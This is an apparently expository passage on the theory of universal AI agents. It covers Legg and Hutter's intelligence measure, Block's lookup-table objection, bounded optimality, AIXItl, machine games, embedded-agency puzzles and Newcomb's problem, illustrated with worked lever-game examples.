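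A lever that gives a reward with a fixed but unknown probability shows why varying the goal helps. We tell the agent that somebody will pull the lever 100 times, and ask it to bet on either "at most k rewards" or "more than k". If the probability is 60 per cent, a competent agent bets on "more than 59" when k is 59 and on "at most 60" when k is 60. The value of k at which its bet changes reveals the probability to within about one per cent. Using more pulls gives a finer scale. An agent that makes some mistakes will change its bet at a slightly wrong value of k. The switcher's table reveals so little about its prior because it records only one choice, which of two levers to try first.

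The policy view can accommodate this without change. If the agent receives the goal as its first percept, a goal-conditioned policy is an ordinary policy with longer histories.

The theorem's assumptions are far from those of universal artificial intelligence, where histories do not reduce to an observed state and AIXI pursues a single utility function. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), addresses the restriction to fully observed environments. The need for many known goals matters more here, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not know the agent's goal and the theorem does not supply it. In the betting example, an agent that always tried to lose would change sides at the same point, so an observer who thought it was trying to win would still find the probability but would misinterpret every bet.

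The claim that an agent "contains" a model is also open to interpretation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is still surprisingly ambiguous, and that one can regard even action policies as implicitly containing a model. Richens and colleagues mean that the policy encodes all the information needed to simulate the environment. The agent need not ever run such a simulation, or have a part of its memory that corresponds to the lever, since a stored table with the right bet for every k would satisfy the theorem.

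The result still constrains the program that implements the policy. Any such program, combined with the extraction algorithm, yields the world model, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that model. If the environment has a million unrelated probabilities and the agent handles all of them well, no short program can implement its policy.

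## The universal intelligence measure and the giant lookup table

A policy leaves its agent's goals open, but one can still measure how well it achieves goals that somebody else sets. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turn this into a definition of intelligence. They collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and took from them a common core, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version, the universal intelligence of a policy π, is

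Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

with the sum running over a very large class of environments μ.

### The parts of the measure

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. Rewards stand in for goals because a tester cannot explain a task to an arbitrary machine, just as an experimenter cannot explain one to a rat and uses food instead. The class contains every computable environment whose rewards never add up to more than 1. This cap keeps the total finite without discounting. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, and discounting would have required a parameter that affects how far ahead an agent plans. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent plans only about 20 cycles ahead.

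K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. Some weighting of this kind is necessary because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter choose simplicity because they want to reward agents, at least on average, for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. An environment that always gives the maximum reward is easy, however complicated its observations are.

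Legg and Hutter use an example to show why they average over environments. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note. By the 13th round, an intelligent player has noticed this and says "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "yes" the intelligent answer, because it was the better bet given the player's experience.

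V is the only term that depends on the agent, and it depends only on the agent's policy. Legg and Hutter explicitly leave open how the agent arrives at its actions, so π could be a program, an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons. Two programs that compute the same policy therefore have the same intelligence, as long as no environment contains the machine running either program or simulates its code.

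Legg and Hutter check the measure against some simple agents. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which has little weight in the measure because it is complex. A basic learner records which action has been rewarded best after each observation and takes that action nine times out of ten. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments. But it cannot learn to alternate between two actions, so a learner that also records earlier cycles scores higher still. These rankings rest on informal arguments, since K is incomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so it is difficult to turn into a practical test.

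AIXI has the highest score because Υ measures the expected reward that AIXI is defined to maximise. Hutter had earlier defined an order relation on agents with AIXI at the top. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, reasons that if AIXI really is optimally intelligent, its theory can supply a definition of intelligence. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence for the measure, and support has to come from the informal definitions and the rankings of simpler agents.

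### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against behavioural definitions of intelligence, long before Legg and Hutter proposed theirs. He uses "psychologism" for the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal information processing that produces it. On this doctrine, two systems could have the same policy, matching in everything they do and would have done under different stimuli, and still differ in intelligence.

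Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have written out in advance every sensible conversation of a certain length. After each message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and sends the next line. It could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both, although it only searches a list. Block attributes the intelligence of its answers to the programmers. He claims that this kind of processing does not produce intelligence, without claiming that only one kind does.

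A thinker with the same policy as Block's machine therefore has the same Υ. Likewise, if worlds A and B of the two-lever game are the only environments, the stored table and the Bayesian calculation both score 1.6.

In another essay, Block points out that everyday descriptions of behaviour refer to the mind. The same movements can be a throw or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on their mental cause. Universal artificial intelligence avoids such descriptions by treating actions as bare symbols, such as L and R. This makes Υ precise, but it also removes the difference between the throw and the dance before Υ is calculated.

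Legg and Hutter accept that a lookup table can be as intelligent as a machine that thinks. They call their approach "unabashedly functional" and consider it irrelevant whether a machine succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. They argue that Υ already partly measures understanding if understanding affects performance, and that it has no practical importance to them if it doesn't.

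This is a good answer for someone who wants to build capable machines, but a less convincing defence of their other claim, that the formula captures the ordinary concept of intelligence. In the banknote story, they call the surviving player dim because he failed to notice a pattern, which is a fact about how he reached his answer. He can still get a low score on Υ, because someone who misses such patterns will lose rewards elsewhere. But if he noticed nothing and by luck had the right response to every history, he would get the highest score.

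*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its processing. The machine is like a suitor who recites love poetry that someone else whispers to him. This may save behaviourism, but it does not help Υ, because a history does not show who composed the words in it.

Legg and Hutter also mention Dowe's proposal to extend the Turing test by requiring a machine to have a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude lookup tables. Anyone who adopts this requirement concedes Block's main point, because compression is a property of the program, and two programs with the same policy can differ in it.

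### How large the table has to be

Another reply is that nobody could build such a machine. With two actions and two percepts, a table for 100 cycles has

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁹⁹ = (4¹⁰⁰ − 1) / 3 ≈ 5.4 · 10⁵⁹

rows. Leaving out the histories that a deterministic policy never produces reduces this to 2¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.3 · 10³⁰. At a billion rows per second, writing them down would take about 40 trillion years.

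This does not answer Block, whose argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. A definition of intelligence should give the right verdict on possible machines as well as actual ones. Legg and Hutter could hardly object, because they reject resource limits as part of the definition. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor would a rat with human-level abilities be more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. By the same reasoning, the size of a table cannot count against its intelligence. (Measures that charge for time and memory could separate the table from the thinker.)

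The table can also be much smaller if later rewards matter less. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) use a version of Υ with discounted rewards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the score of any policy, including AIXI's. Their proof uses a lookup table that copies a policy's actions for the first k cycles and takes an arbitrary action afterwards. This changes the score by at most the share of the total discount weight that falls after cycle k.

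Suppose each cycle counts half as much as the one before. Less than a thousandth of the weight then falls after the tenth cycle, so with two possible percepts, a table of 1,023 reachable rows is enough to come within 0.001 of AIXI's score. Finding the right entries would be hard, but the finished table would fit on a sheet of paper. If each cycle instead counts 99 per cent as much as the one before, the same accuracy requires 688 cycles and about 10²⁰⁷ rows.

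The size of the table does matter as evidence about real machines. If a machine of ordinary size performs well over long lifetimes in many environments, it must be calculating some of its answers rather than looking them all up. An engineer can therefore infer something about the machine's internal workings from a high score, even though the definition refers only to behaviour. This inference fails if the machine's designer knows the test in advance. For example, in a test that uses 1,000 deterministic environments for 20 cycles each, a deterministic policy meets at most 20,000 histories, and a table of that size is easy to store.

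### The choice of reference machine

The weights in Υ also depend on the reference machine. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a constant, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the switch can change the ranking of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple.

In the two-lever game, the weights of worlds A and B stand in for the reference machine. Swapping the weights, 0.6 and 0.4, lowers the switcher's score from 1.6 to 1.4 and raises the score of the corresponding policy that starts with R from 1.4 to 1.6, although neither lookup table has changed.

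The weights have limited influence in this game. Each of the other six distinguishable policies does no better in either world than one of these two, so no choice of weights can put it ahead of both. The weights are not limited in this way in the full class of computable environments. Legg's thesis cites AIXI's Pareto optimality as one of the strongest results about it, meaning that no agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class. If a rival acts differently from a given policy after some history, one can construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it does not.

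A similar environment can give AIXI a very low score. Suppose that AIXI, defined with one reference machine, starts with action α, and that an environment gives rewards of 0 forever if the first action is α and 1 forever otherwise. A program for this environment only needs to contain that action, so the environment is computable even though AIXI is not. Under a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

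Leike and Hutter also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI the dogmatic prior described earlier. This prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows a chosen computable policy π, but gives rewards of 0 forever once the agent deviates. It gives a weight of ε/2 to ξ itself, for a small ε. Both predict the same percepts while the agent follows π, so following π never provides evidence against the first environment. Deviating is always worth at most ε/(1 + ε), so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. If π scores close to the minimum under the original measure, AIXI with this prior can too.

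We can add such a threat to the two-lever game by bringing back lever S, which always gives 0.65, and adding a world H in which pulling L or R ends all rewards. H has weight p, and A and B share the rest in the ratio 6 to 4. Pulling S twice is still worth 1.3, but starting with L is now worth (1 − p) · 1.6, so the best policy never pulls L if p exceeds 0.1875.

The dogmatic prior can also make almost any policy look intelligent. If the measure uses a dogmatic prior for "do nothing", doing nothing scores close to the maximum. For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter construct another prior that scrambles the actions with a random string, so rewards no longer depend on what the agent does and all policies get the same score.

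Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural but know of no satisfactory way to exclude them. One could require that the two machines can run each other's programs with little extra code, but running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or ten bits for ε = 0.001. The requirement would also need its own reference machine. Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting environments, though it welcomes the idea of judging intelligence by performance in many of them.

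Intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense therefore depends on both the policy and the weights. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of any two deterministic policies that behave differently in some environment. But Block's machine and a thinker with the same policy have the same score under every choice of weights, so the dependence on weights does not help Block's argument.

### Mixtures of agents

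Because the score depends only on policies, one can combine agents without knowing how they work. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) do this with a method borrowed from sortition, the selection of officials by lottery. A lottery at the start picks one agent from a group, with probability wᵢ for agent πᵢ, and that agent acts throughout the interaction. The expected total reward is the average of the agents' expected totals, weighted by wᵢ.

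A program can do this by drawing a random number and storing the result. A function from histories to action probabilities has neither a memory nor a random number generator, but Alexander and colleagues construct one with the same performance. After a history h, it takes action a with probability

Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(ha) / Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ(h).

Here Pᵢ(h) is the probability that agent i takes the actions in h if it receives the percepts in h, and ha is the history h followed by the action a. The history replaces the stored random number because past actions are evidence about which agent is playing.

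For example, a mixture could give a weight of 1/2 each to Steady, which always pulls L, and a player that always pulls R. The mixture's first pull is L or R with equal probability. If it is L, only Steady could have made it, so the second pull is also L. The mixture scores ½ · 1.2 + ½ · 0.8 = 1. The formula would divide by zero for histories that no agent in the group could produce, so the definition makes all actions equally likely after those histories.

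Alexander and colleagues prove that the intelligence of a mixture of agents is the weighted average of its members' intelligences. This holds for Υ and for any other measure that adds up performance across environments with fixed non-negative weights. A mixture therefore cannot score above its best member or below its worst. They also show that an agent that is a strict local maximum or minimum of such a measure is deterministic in a certain formal sense, so access to genuine randomness would not improve the best agents.

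These results depend on identifying agents with policies. Under this identification, AIXI, which has no program, can be mixed with a stored table, and the lottery program is the same agent as the function that stores nothing. If intelligence depended on internal processing, as Block argues, the average of the members' scores might be a poor measure of a mixture's intelligence. A mixture of Block's machine and a thinker with the same policy behaves exactly like either of them, so it has the same Υ.

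The same technique works for environments. Alexander and colleagues show that, under weak technical conditions, any measure based on average performance across environments equals performance in one environment, up to a constant factor. Performance across a "wide range of environments" is therefore equivalent to performance in a single, very complicated one.

Some ordinary programs have no counterpart in this framework. Alexander and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the computer's clock when it starts, then plays as one agent if it started before noon and as another if it started after. This program does not define a policy, because the time on the clock is not part of the history.

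## Agents whose thinking takes time

Time also passes while a program works out its next action, and the history doesn't record it. In universal artificial intelligence, the environment waits for each action, whether it takes a microsecond or a century. In a timed chess game, a player who takes too long over a move loses, however good the move is.

### What a program does on a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a theory of agents that have to compute their actions in time, five years before Hutter introduced AIXI. The theory starts from an "agent function" from percept sequences to actions, which is a deterministic policy. At this stage, it is concerned with what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

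The agent program is a separate object. It runs on an architecture M, an interpreter that works in short time steps. In each step, M takes the program l, its internal state and the latest percept, executes a limited number of instructions, and returns a new state and an action:

M(l, state, percept) = (new state, action).

If the program l has not chosen an action by the end of a time step, the action may be a null action, meaning that the agent does nothing yet. Agent(l, M) is the policy that maps each possible sequence of percepts to the actions l produces when run on the machine M. The same program can have a different policy on a faster machine, because the agent does nothing for fewer steps before it acts.

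Russell and Subramanian call a policy feasible for a machine M if some program produces it when run on M. Feasibility is stricter than computability. A policy is computable if some program eventually returns the policy's action for each history, but it is feasible only if a program running on M produces each action at the right time step.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end returns a perfect move when it finishes. On an ordinary computer under tournament rules, however, its policy is a long series of null actions that continues after its time has run out, so it loses its games. Russell and Subramanian call such a system "calculatively rational" because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it began to think.

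They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. A bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest value on the given machine:

l_opt = argmax over l of V(Agent(l, M)).

There are at most 2^(2²⁶) different programs for a machine with eight megabytes of memory. Because this number is finite, at least one program has the best expected tournament results, although nobody knows which. Its policy will usually differ from the best unconstrained policy, which perhaps no program can produce on that machine.

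The best program may even prefer a worse method of choosing. Russell and Subramanian consider an automated mail sorter, which has to send each letter to a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and their answers are worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, and the sorter uses the best answer it has by then. The slowest procedure alone is worth only 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time on three letters out of ten. Running the three in order of speed is worth

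0.5 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.25,

since half of all deadlines fall between the first answer and the second, and three in ten fall after the second. (The third procedure never finishes.) The 5-second procedure alone also gives 0.25. If the fastest procedure's answer were worth 0.3 instead of 0.2, it would pay to start with it, because running it before the 5-second procedure would be worth 0.30. With unlimited time, only the slowest procedure would matter.

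A faster machine or a new deadline can change which program is best. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, and construct programs that have it under any real-time constraint.

### How AIXItl chooses among programs

No program computes AIXI, so no machine can run it. Hutter's computable substitute is AIXItl, which he named only later, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. He assumes that some program of at most l bits computes sufficiently intelligent actions in at most t steps per cycle. AIXItl runs all programs within these limits and uses the best output. The difficulty is recognising which output is best.

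Hutter first considered putting the limits on the environments. An agent could use a mixture of all sufficiently short and fast hypotheses, then plan by expectimax. In chess, this would guarantee only that the agent outperforms players that search every line of play by brute force. Such players play very badly in a reasonable amount of time, so he put the limits on the agent programs instead.

The ideal way to rate a program p after a history h would be its expected future reward under the universal prior, C(p | h). No program can compute this number, but programs can approximate it from below. Hutter therefore requires each program to output a number w along with its action, as an estimate of its own future reward. To keep programs from exaggerating, he admits only those with a proof that w never exceeds C(p | h), whatever the history. The algorithm works as follows:

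1. Generate every string of a fixed length l_P and check whether it encodes a proof that some program never overrates itself. Keep the programs that have such proofs.
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Give each remaining program t steps per cycle. If a program has not finished by then, stop it, set its claim w to 0 and assign it an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, run all the programs on the history so far, and take the action of the program with the highest claim.

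Different programs can win in different cycles, so each program must be able to continue from a history that other programs produced. Hutter notes that this may be hard, just as chess players find it difficult to take over somebody else's game.

His main theorem is that, after every history, AIXItl's claim is at least as high as the claim of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. Each cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. With programs of 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, and a million steps for each program, one cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps, or about 40 billion years on a computer that executes 10¹⁸ steps per second. The search for proofs adds a set-up time on the order of l_P · 2^(l_P), which is typically much longer than a cycle because the proofs are much longer than the programs.

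AIXItl therefore far exceeds the time limit it sets for its candidates. Hutter would have preferred an agent that works within time t and is at least as intelligent as every other such agent, but he suspects that none exists. Bounded optimality is a weaker requirement, because the program needs only the best average performance over the environments and does not have to do the search itself.

AIXItl depends on claims and proofs, which a policy does not contain. Suppose we apply its selection rule to the two-lever game and admit only two programs. The first stores the switcher's table and always claims 0, which is valid because it never exceeds the true value. The second always pulls R and claims 0.8 at the start, which is its expected reward. AIXItl then pulls R first, although the stored table would have earned 1.6. If we add a third program with the same policy as the first but a claim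 of 1.6, AIXItl pulls L instead.

One could extend the policy view by treating a program's claim as part of its action, so that programs with different claims have different policies. This does not work for proofs, because the length of the shortest proof about a program depends on its code. Two programs can give the same actions and claims while only one has a proof short enough for AIXItl to find.

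Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl may overlook programs that act well but cannot justify their actions in time, and programs whose claims are valid but hard to prove. He doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, a program can act well without some process of justifying its actions. (Block's machine is a possible exception, since its programmers did the judging in advance.) But he concedes that the justification might not translate into an estimate of future reward.

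### Making utility depend on the program

Bounded optimality keeps the same utility function but has the theorist choose from a smaller set of policies. A program's value still depends only on the policy it produces on the machine. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, change the utility function instead.

In their "machine games", each player chooses a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a program. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input. This number can represent running time, memory, program length or the effort of finding a replacement for the player's current strategy. A player's utility depends on the inputs, actions and complexities of all the machines. For example, a player might care only that its program runs faster than its rival's.

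In one game, a player sees a long odd number and is asked whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computation doesn't reduce the player's payoff, the player should always work out the answer. If computation reduces the payoff substantially and the number is long, the player should decline.

Penalizing computation also breaks the rule, noted by Wyeth and Hutter, that a policy that is best at the start remains best later, except with probability zero. Their remark assumes no such penalty. In the prime game, the best plan before seeing the number is to decline. But for any particular number, a program that prints the right answer without calculating anything does better. As Halpern and Pass point out, the player could choose that program only if it already knew the right answer.

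Their version of rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of programs where neither player would gain by switching. In the ordinary game's equilibrium, each player chooses each move with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that a player loses 1 point for using a deterministic program and 2 points for using one that randomises. Before these deductions, a player who randomises gets an average of what the three moves would earn separately, so at least one move earns that much by itself. Always playing that move saves a point, so neither player randomises in an equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them is not winning, and that player would gain by switching to the move that beats the other's.

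The result holds even without a direct penalty for randomness. Halpern and Pass also consider a version in which the first 10,000 steps carry no penalty and the players have fair coins. A program that tosses a coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it cannot produce exactly 1/3. The players can therefore come extremely close to an equilibrium but not reach it. If randomising carries no penalty, Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under suitable conditions.

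The two-lever game shows what happens for a single player when utility depends on the program. In this example, every computing step during the game lowers utility by 0.05, and we compare three programs.

| Program | Policy | Expected reward | Steps | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the best policy | Switcher | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Looks up the stored table | Switcher | 1.6 | 2 | 1.5 |
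| Always pulls L | Steady | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The switcher's policy has a net utility of 1.1 when implemented by one program and 1.5 when implemented by another. No function that takes only the policy as input can return both numbers. Such a function also cannot rank the switcher's policy against Steady's, because Steady is better than one of the switcher's programs and worse than the other.

A defender of the policy view could give each policy the highest net utility of any program that computes it. The switcher would then be worth 1.5 and Steady 1.2. This is reasonable for a designer who can choose any program, but it gives the wrong value for a machine that already runs the calculating program. The program with the highest net utility may also be unavailable. If the machine has no room for the table, the designer's best choice is a program that pulls L twice, so the best available program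 no longer computes the best policy.

The ranking of programs also depends on what the penalty applies to. In the ten-cycle game, the best policy has an expected reward of 9.6, and a penalty of 0.00001 for each of the table's 349,525 rows would reduce this by about 3.5. The same penalty on code length would hardly affect the short calculating program.

Bounded optimality can reproduce the figures in the table without making utility depend on the program. Suppose each computing step takes one time step, and each time step without a pull lowers utility by 0.05. Over the game, the calculating program waits for ten time steps and the program with the stored table waits for two. Their histories differ, so they have different policies, and a utility function over histories can assign them 1.1 and 1.5. For tasks where each time step lowers utility by a fixed amount c, Russell and Subramanian prove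 that the best program uses the procedure with the highest q − c · t, where q is the value of the procedure's answer and t is its running time.

The policy view therefore works if time is the only resource that thinking uses and the history records time finely enough. It doesn't work if thinking also adds to an electricity bill that the history leaves out, because two programs can act at exactly the same moments while one uses twice as much power.

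Halpern and Pass discuss the objection that their framework can explain any behaviour. For any computable strategy, one can penalise the alternatives so heavily that the strategy is best whatever the other players do. The trivial utility function can likewise explain any behaviour. Halpern and Pass reply that people do continue with strategies they know to be inferior because switching takes effort.

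A stronger defence is that simple penalties, chosen in advance, can explain familiar behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. Suppose they play a fixed number of rounds, and one of them plays tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. The other player can gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but has to use memory to keep track of the rounds. If each round counts 90 per cent as much as the one before, a gain of 2 after 50 rounds is worth only about 0.01 at the start. A memory penalty slightly larger than that removes the incentive to defect. Halpern and Pass show that tit for tat is then an equilibrium strategy in sufficiently long games, even though players who could use memory without penalty would defect in every round.

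### Thoughts as actions

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". One way to do this is to treat each thought as an action whose use of time reduces utility. In a chess program, examining another position is one such action. A higher level of the program, called the metalevel, decides which position to examine and when to stop. This reasoning about reasoning is called metareasoning.

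The metalevel also has to compute its decisions, which leads to a regress. Suppose that a player in the two-lever game has no stored table. It can either calculate the best policy, for a net reward of 1.1, or pull L twice without thinking, for 1.2, so it should pull L. But if the player needs three steps to compare these options, the comparison reduces its reward by 0.15 and leaves it with 1.05, less than if it had started calculating immediately. Working out first whether the comparison is worthwhile would also reduce its reward. The player does best by pulling L without deliberating, but it cannot check this by reasoning without losing some of the reward.

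Russell and Subramanian note that the metalevel problem is often harder than the original one. Real chess programs use crude rules to limit their search. It is hard to see how an ideal metareasoner could justify such a rule for a single move, since a better choice of computations nearly always exists. The rule is easier to justify for a program that will face many positions, because one can then judge it by its average results. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the shift in moral philosophy from evaluating single acts to evaluating general rules.

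This solution stops the regress because the designer, not the agent, looks for the best program, and the theory ignores the computation this search takes. Halpern and Pass make the same choice explicitly. They count the computation a player uses to run a machine, but not the computation needed to work out which machine is best. They consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the game.

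Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, apply this idea to agents that the environment itself computes. Such an agent affects its environment just by predicting the results of its actions, so its predictions have to account for their own effects. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by assigning a value to every possible initial program, given the computing resources the environment provides, and selecting the program with the highest value. That program handles self-reference only as far as doing so increases its value. They also restate bounded optimality in AIXI's terms, with a universal prior and limits on time and memory. Their definition is uncomputable, although the agent it selects is computable. Building the agent still requires searching for it, and the definition puts no limit on how long that may take.

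The policy view could also accommodate thoughts by adding a symbol for each operation to the set of actions and recording these symbols in the history. A policy would then specify the next operation as well as the next pull. If an operation is as large as "search eight moves ahead", the program still does a lot of work between symbols that the history doesn't account for. If the operations are single machine instructions, the hardware executes them without any further decision, and the regress ends. But the policy then describes every step of the program, so the stored table and the calculating program count as different agents, which removes the reason for identifying an agent with its policy.

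### The Heating Up game

Thinking can reduce an agent's reward when the environment reacts to the machine doing the thinking. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X breaks the box open and takes all ten, but requires the agent to reverse a hash, a computation designed to be very difficult. The box contains a thermometer, and if the agent gives off too much heat, the box destroys the prizes and leaves the agent with nothing.

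Soares presents this as a case that Hutter's model cannot capture. In that model, the agent and the environment have separate working memories, and neither can read the other's. The thermometer in effect gives the environment some information about the agent's memory. An agent that had already stored the solution could take all ten prizes, while one that had to calculate it would get nothing, even though both had chosen X.

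A reader of the LessWrong post *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* (So8res, 2015) objected that the machine could have sensors that report its temperature as part of its observations, so the agent could learn how its heat affects the outcome. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) makes a similar reply and does not consider the example a good one. He argues that if an approximation to AIXI controls which computations run on its hardware, it will learn their effects. If it has no such control, he considers the problem somewhat unfair, but with enough experience of similar situations the approximation can still predict that it will heat up.

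Wyeth is right about prediction, because if a program is deterministic, the history determines which computations it performs and therefore how much heat it produces. An ordinary environment, which responds only to the history and the latest action, can then reproduce the rewards. After a few attempts, the agent could learn that X gives a reward of 0 and P gives a reward of 1, and it would then choose P.

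This is less helpful for choosing a program. The agent has learned to expect the rewards that its present program would produce. Suppose the program always tries to reverse the hash before it decides, so it overheats even when it chooses P. The agent would learn that every action gives 0. A different program could have taken a prize without thinking, but the learned environment does not show this, because none of the agent's actions means "think less". Wyeth can call this unfair to the agent, but a designer who compares programs still has to deal with it.

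His reply also concerns approximations that run on physical hardware. Orseau and Ring, by contrast, claim that neither AIXI nor AIXItl, as originally defined, can predict or control how its actions affect the device that computes it.

Wyeth proposes a harder version of the game, in which the heat makes the hardware take actions that the agent did not intend. In the two-lever game, suppose that the calculation heats the machine so much that its second pull is random. The expectimax formula still gives a first pull of L a value of 1.6, although the true expected reward is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. AIXI would not learn from past errors to expect more of them, because the formula takes the agent's actions as inputs and does not assign them probabilities.

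Limiting the computation does not make the agent fit inside its world either. Soares considers a predictor whose hypotheses are only the environments that need at most t steps per turn. The predictor needs more than t steps per turn to run all of these hypotheses, so any environment that contained it would also need more than t steps, and it would assign probability zero to its own existence. He cites AIXItl as an example, although the argument fits Hutter's first attempt better, since AIXItl limits the agent programs and not the environments. Soares concludes that an agent in the real world must reason about environments it cannot compute. It would have to be uncertain about the results of calculations as well as about facts, and he knew of no satisfactory theory of such uncertainty.

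Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address bounded rationality. AIXI has no reason to save computing time or use a calculator or scratchpad, because it already has the result of any calculation it could do with them. He tried to imagine an AIXI that sends a few bits of advice to a weaker reasoner, but found that AIXI's computing power left little of interest to study. He thinks work on approximations to AIXI may still be useful. In his view, a complete theory of bounded rationality would have to supply something like the best program for a given physical machine, and even an approximate solution would seem to solve artificial intelligence in practice.

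He instead asks how an embedded agent should act if it has unlimited computing power, and concedes that this could become a "theory of nothing". In a universe with limited computing power, every agent inside it is limited too. One can imagine giving the agent and its environment more and more power, but the result may depend on whose power grows faster.

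## Newcomb's problem and agents that predict themselves

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is difficult even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

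Evidential decision theory treats the agent's action as evidence about the contents of the box. After one-boxing, the chance of a million is 0.99, and after two-boxing it is 0.01. The expected values are

one box: 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000,
two boxes: 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = 11,000.

Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so the chance of getting the million is the same for both actions. If that chance is one half, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the chance is. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4 per cent of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent favoured one-boxing.

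With these amounts, one-boxing has the higher evidential value even if the predictor is right just over half the time (more than 50.05 per cent). In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) argue that problems with this structure are fairly common, for example when employers predict whether an employee will be trustworthy. Predictions about an AI could be more accurate, because the predictor might have its source code.

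### What an environment defined on actions leaves out

Representing Newcomb's problem as an ordinary environment ν(e | h, a) requires specifying the probability of finding the million after one-boxing and after two-boxing. If these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, one-boxing is the best policy, but if both are 0.5, two-boxing is. The two decision theories disagree about which probabilities to use, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that such a model cannot properly formalise the problem.

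A variant in which the agent first looks into the opaque box shows that the difficulty isn't just the choice of numbers. Suppose an agent following one policy looks and then takes only that box, whatever is in it, while an agent following another looks and then takes both boxes. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each policy, the first agent sees the million with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01. But when they look, both agents have the same history and have taken the same action, so an ordinary environment must give them the same chance of seeing the million. Therefore no ordinary environment can represent this predictor.

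The agent can still be a policy here, but the environment must take that policy as an additional input, written ν(e | h, a, π). Each policy then has a definite value, and the theorist can look for the best one as before.

### Three sequential decision theories

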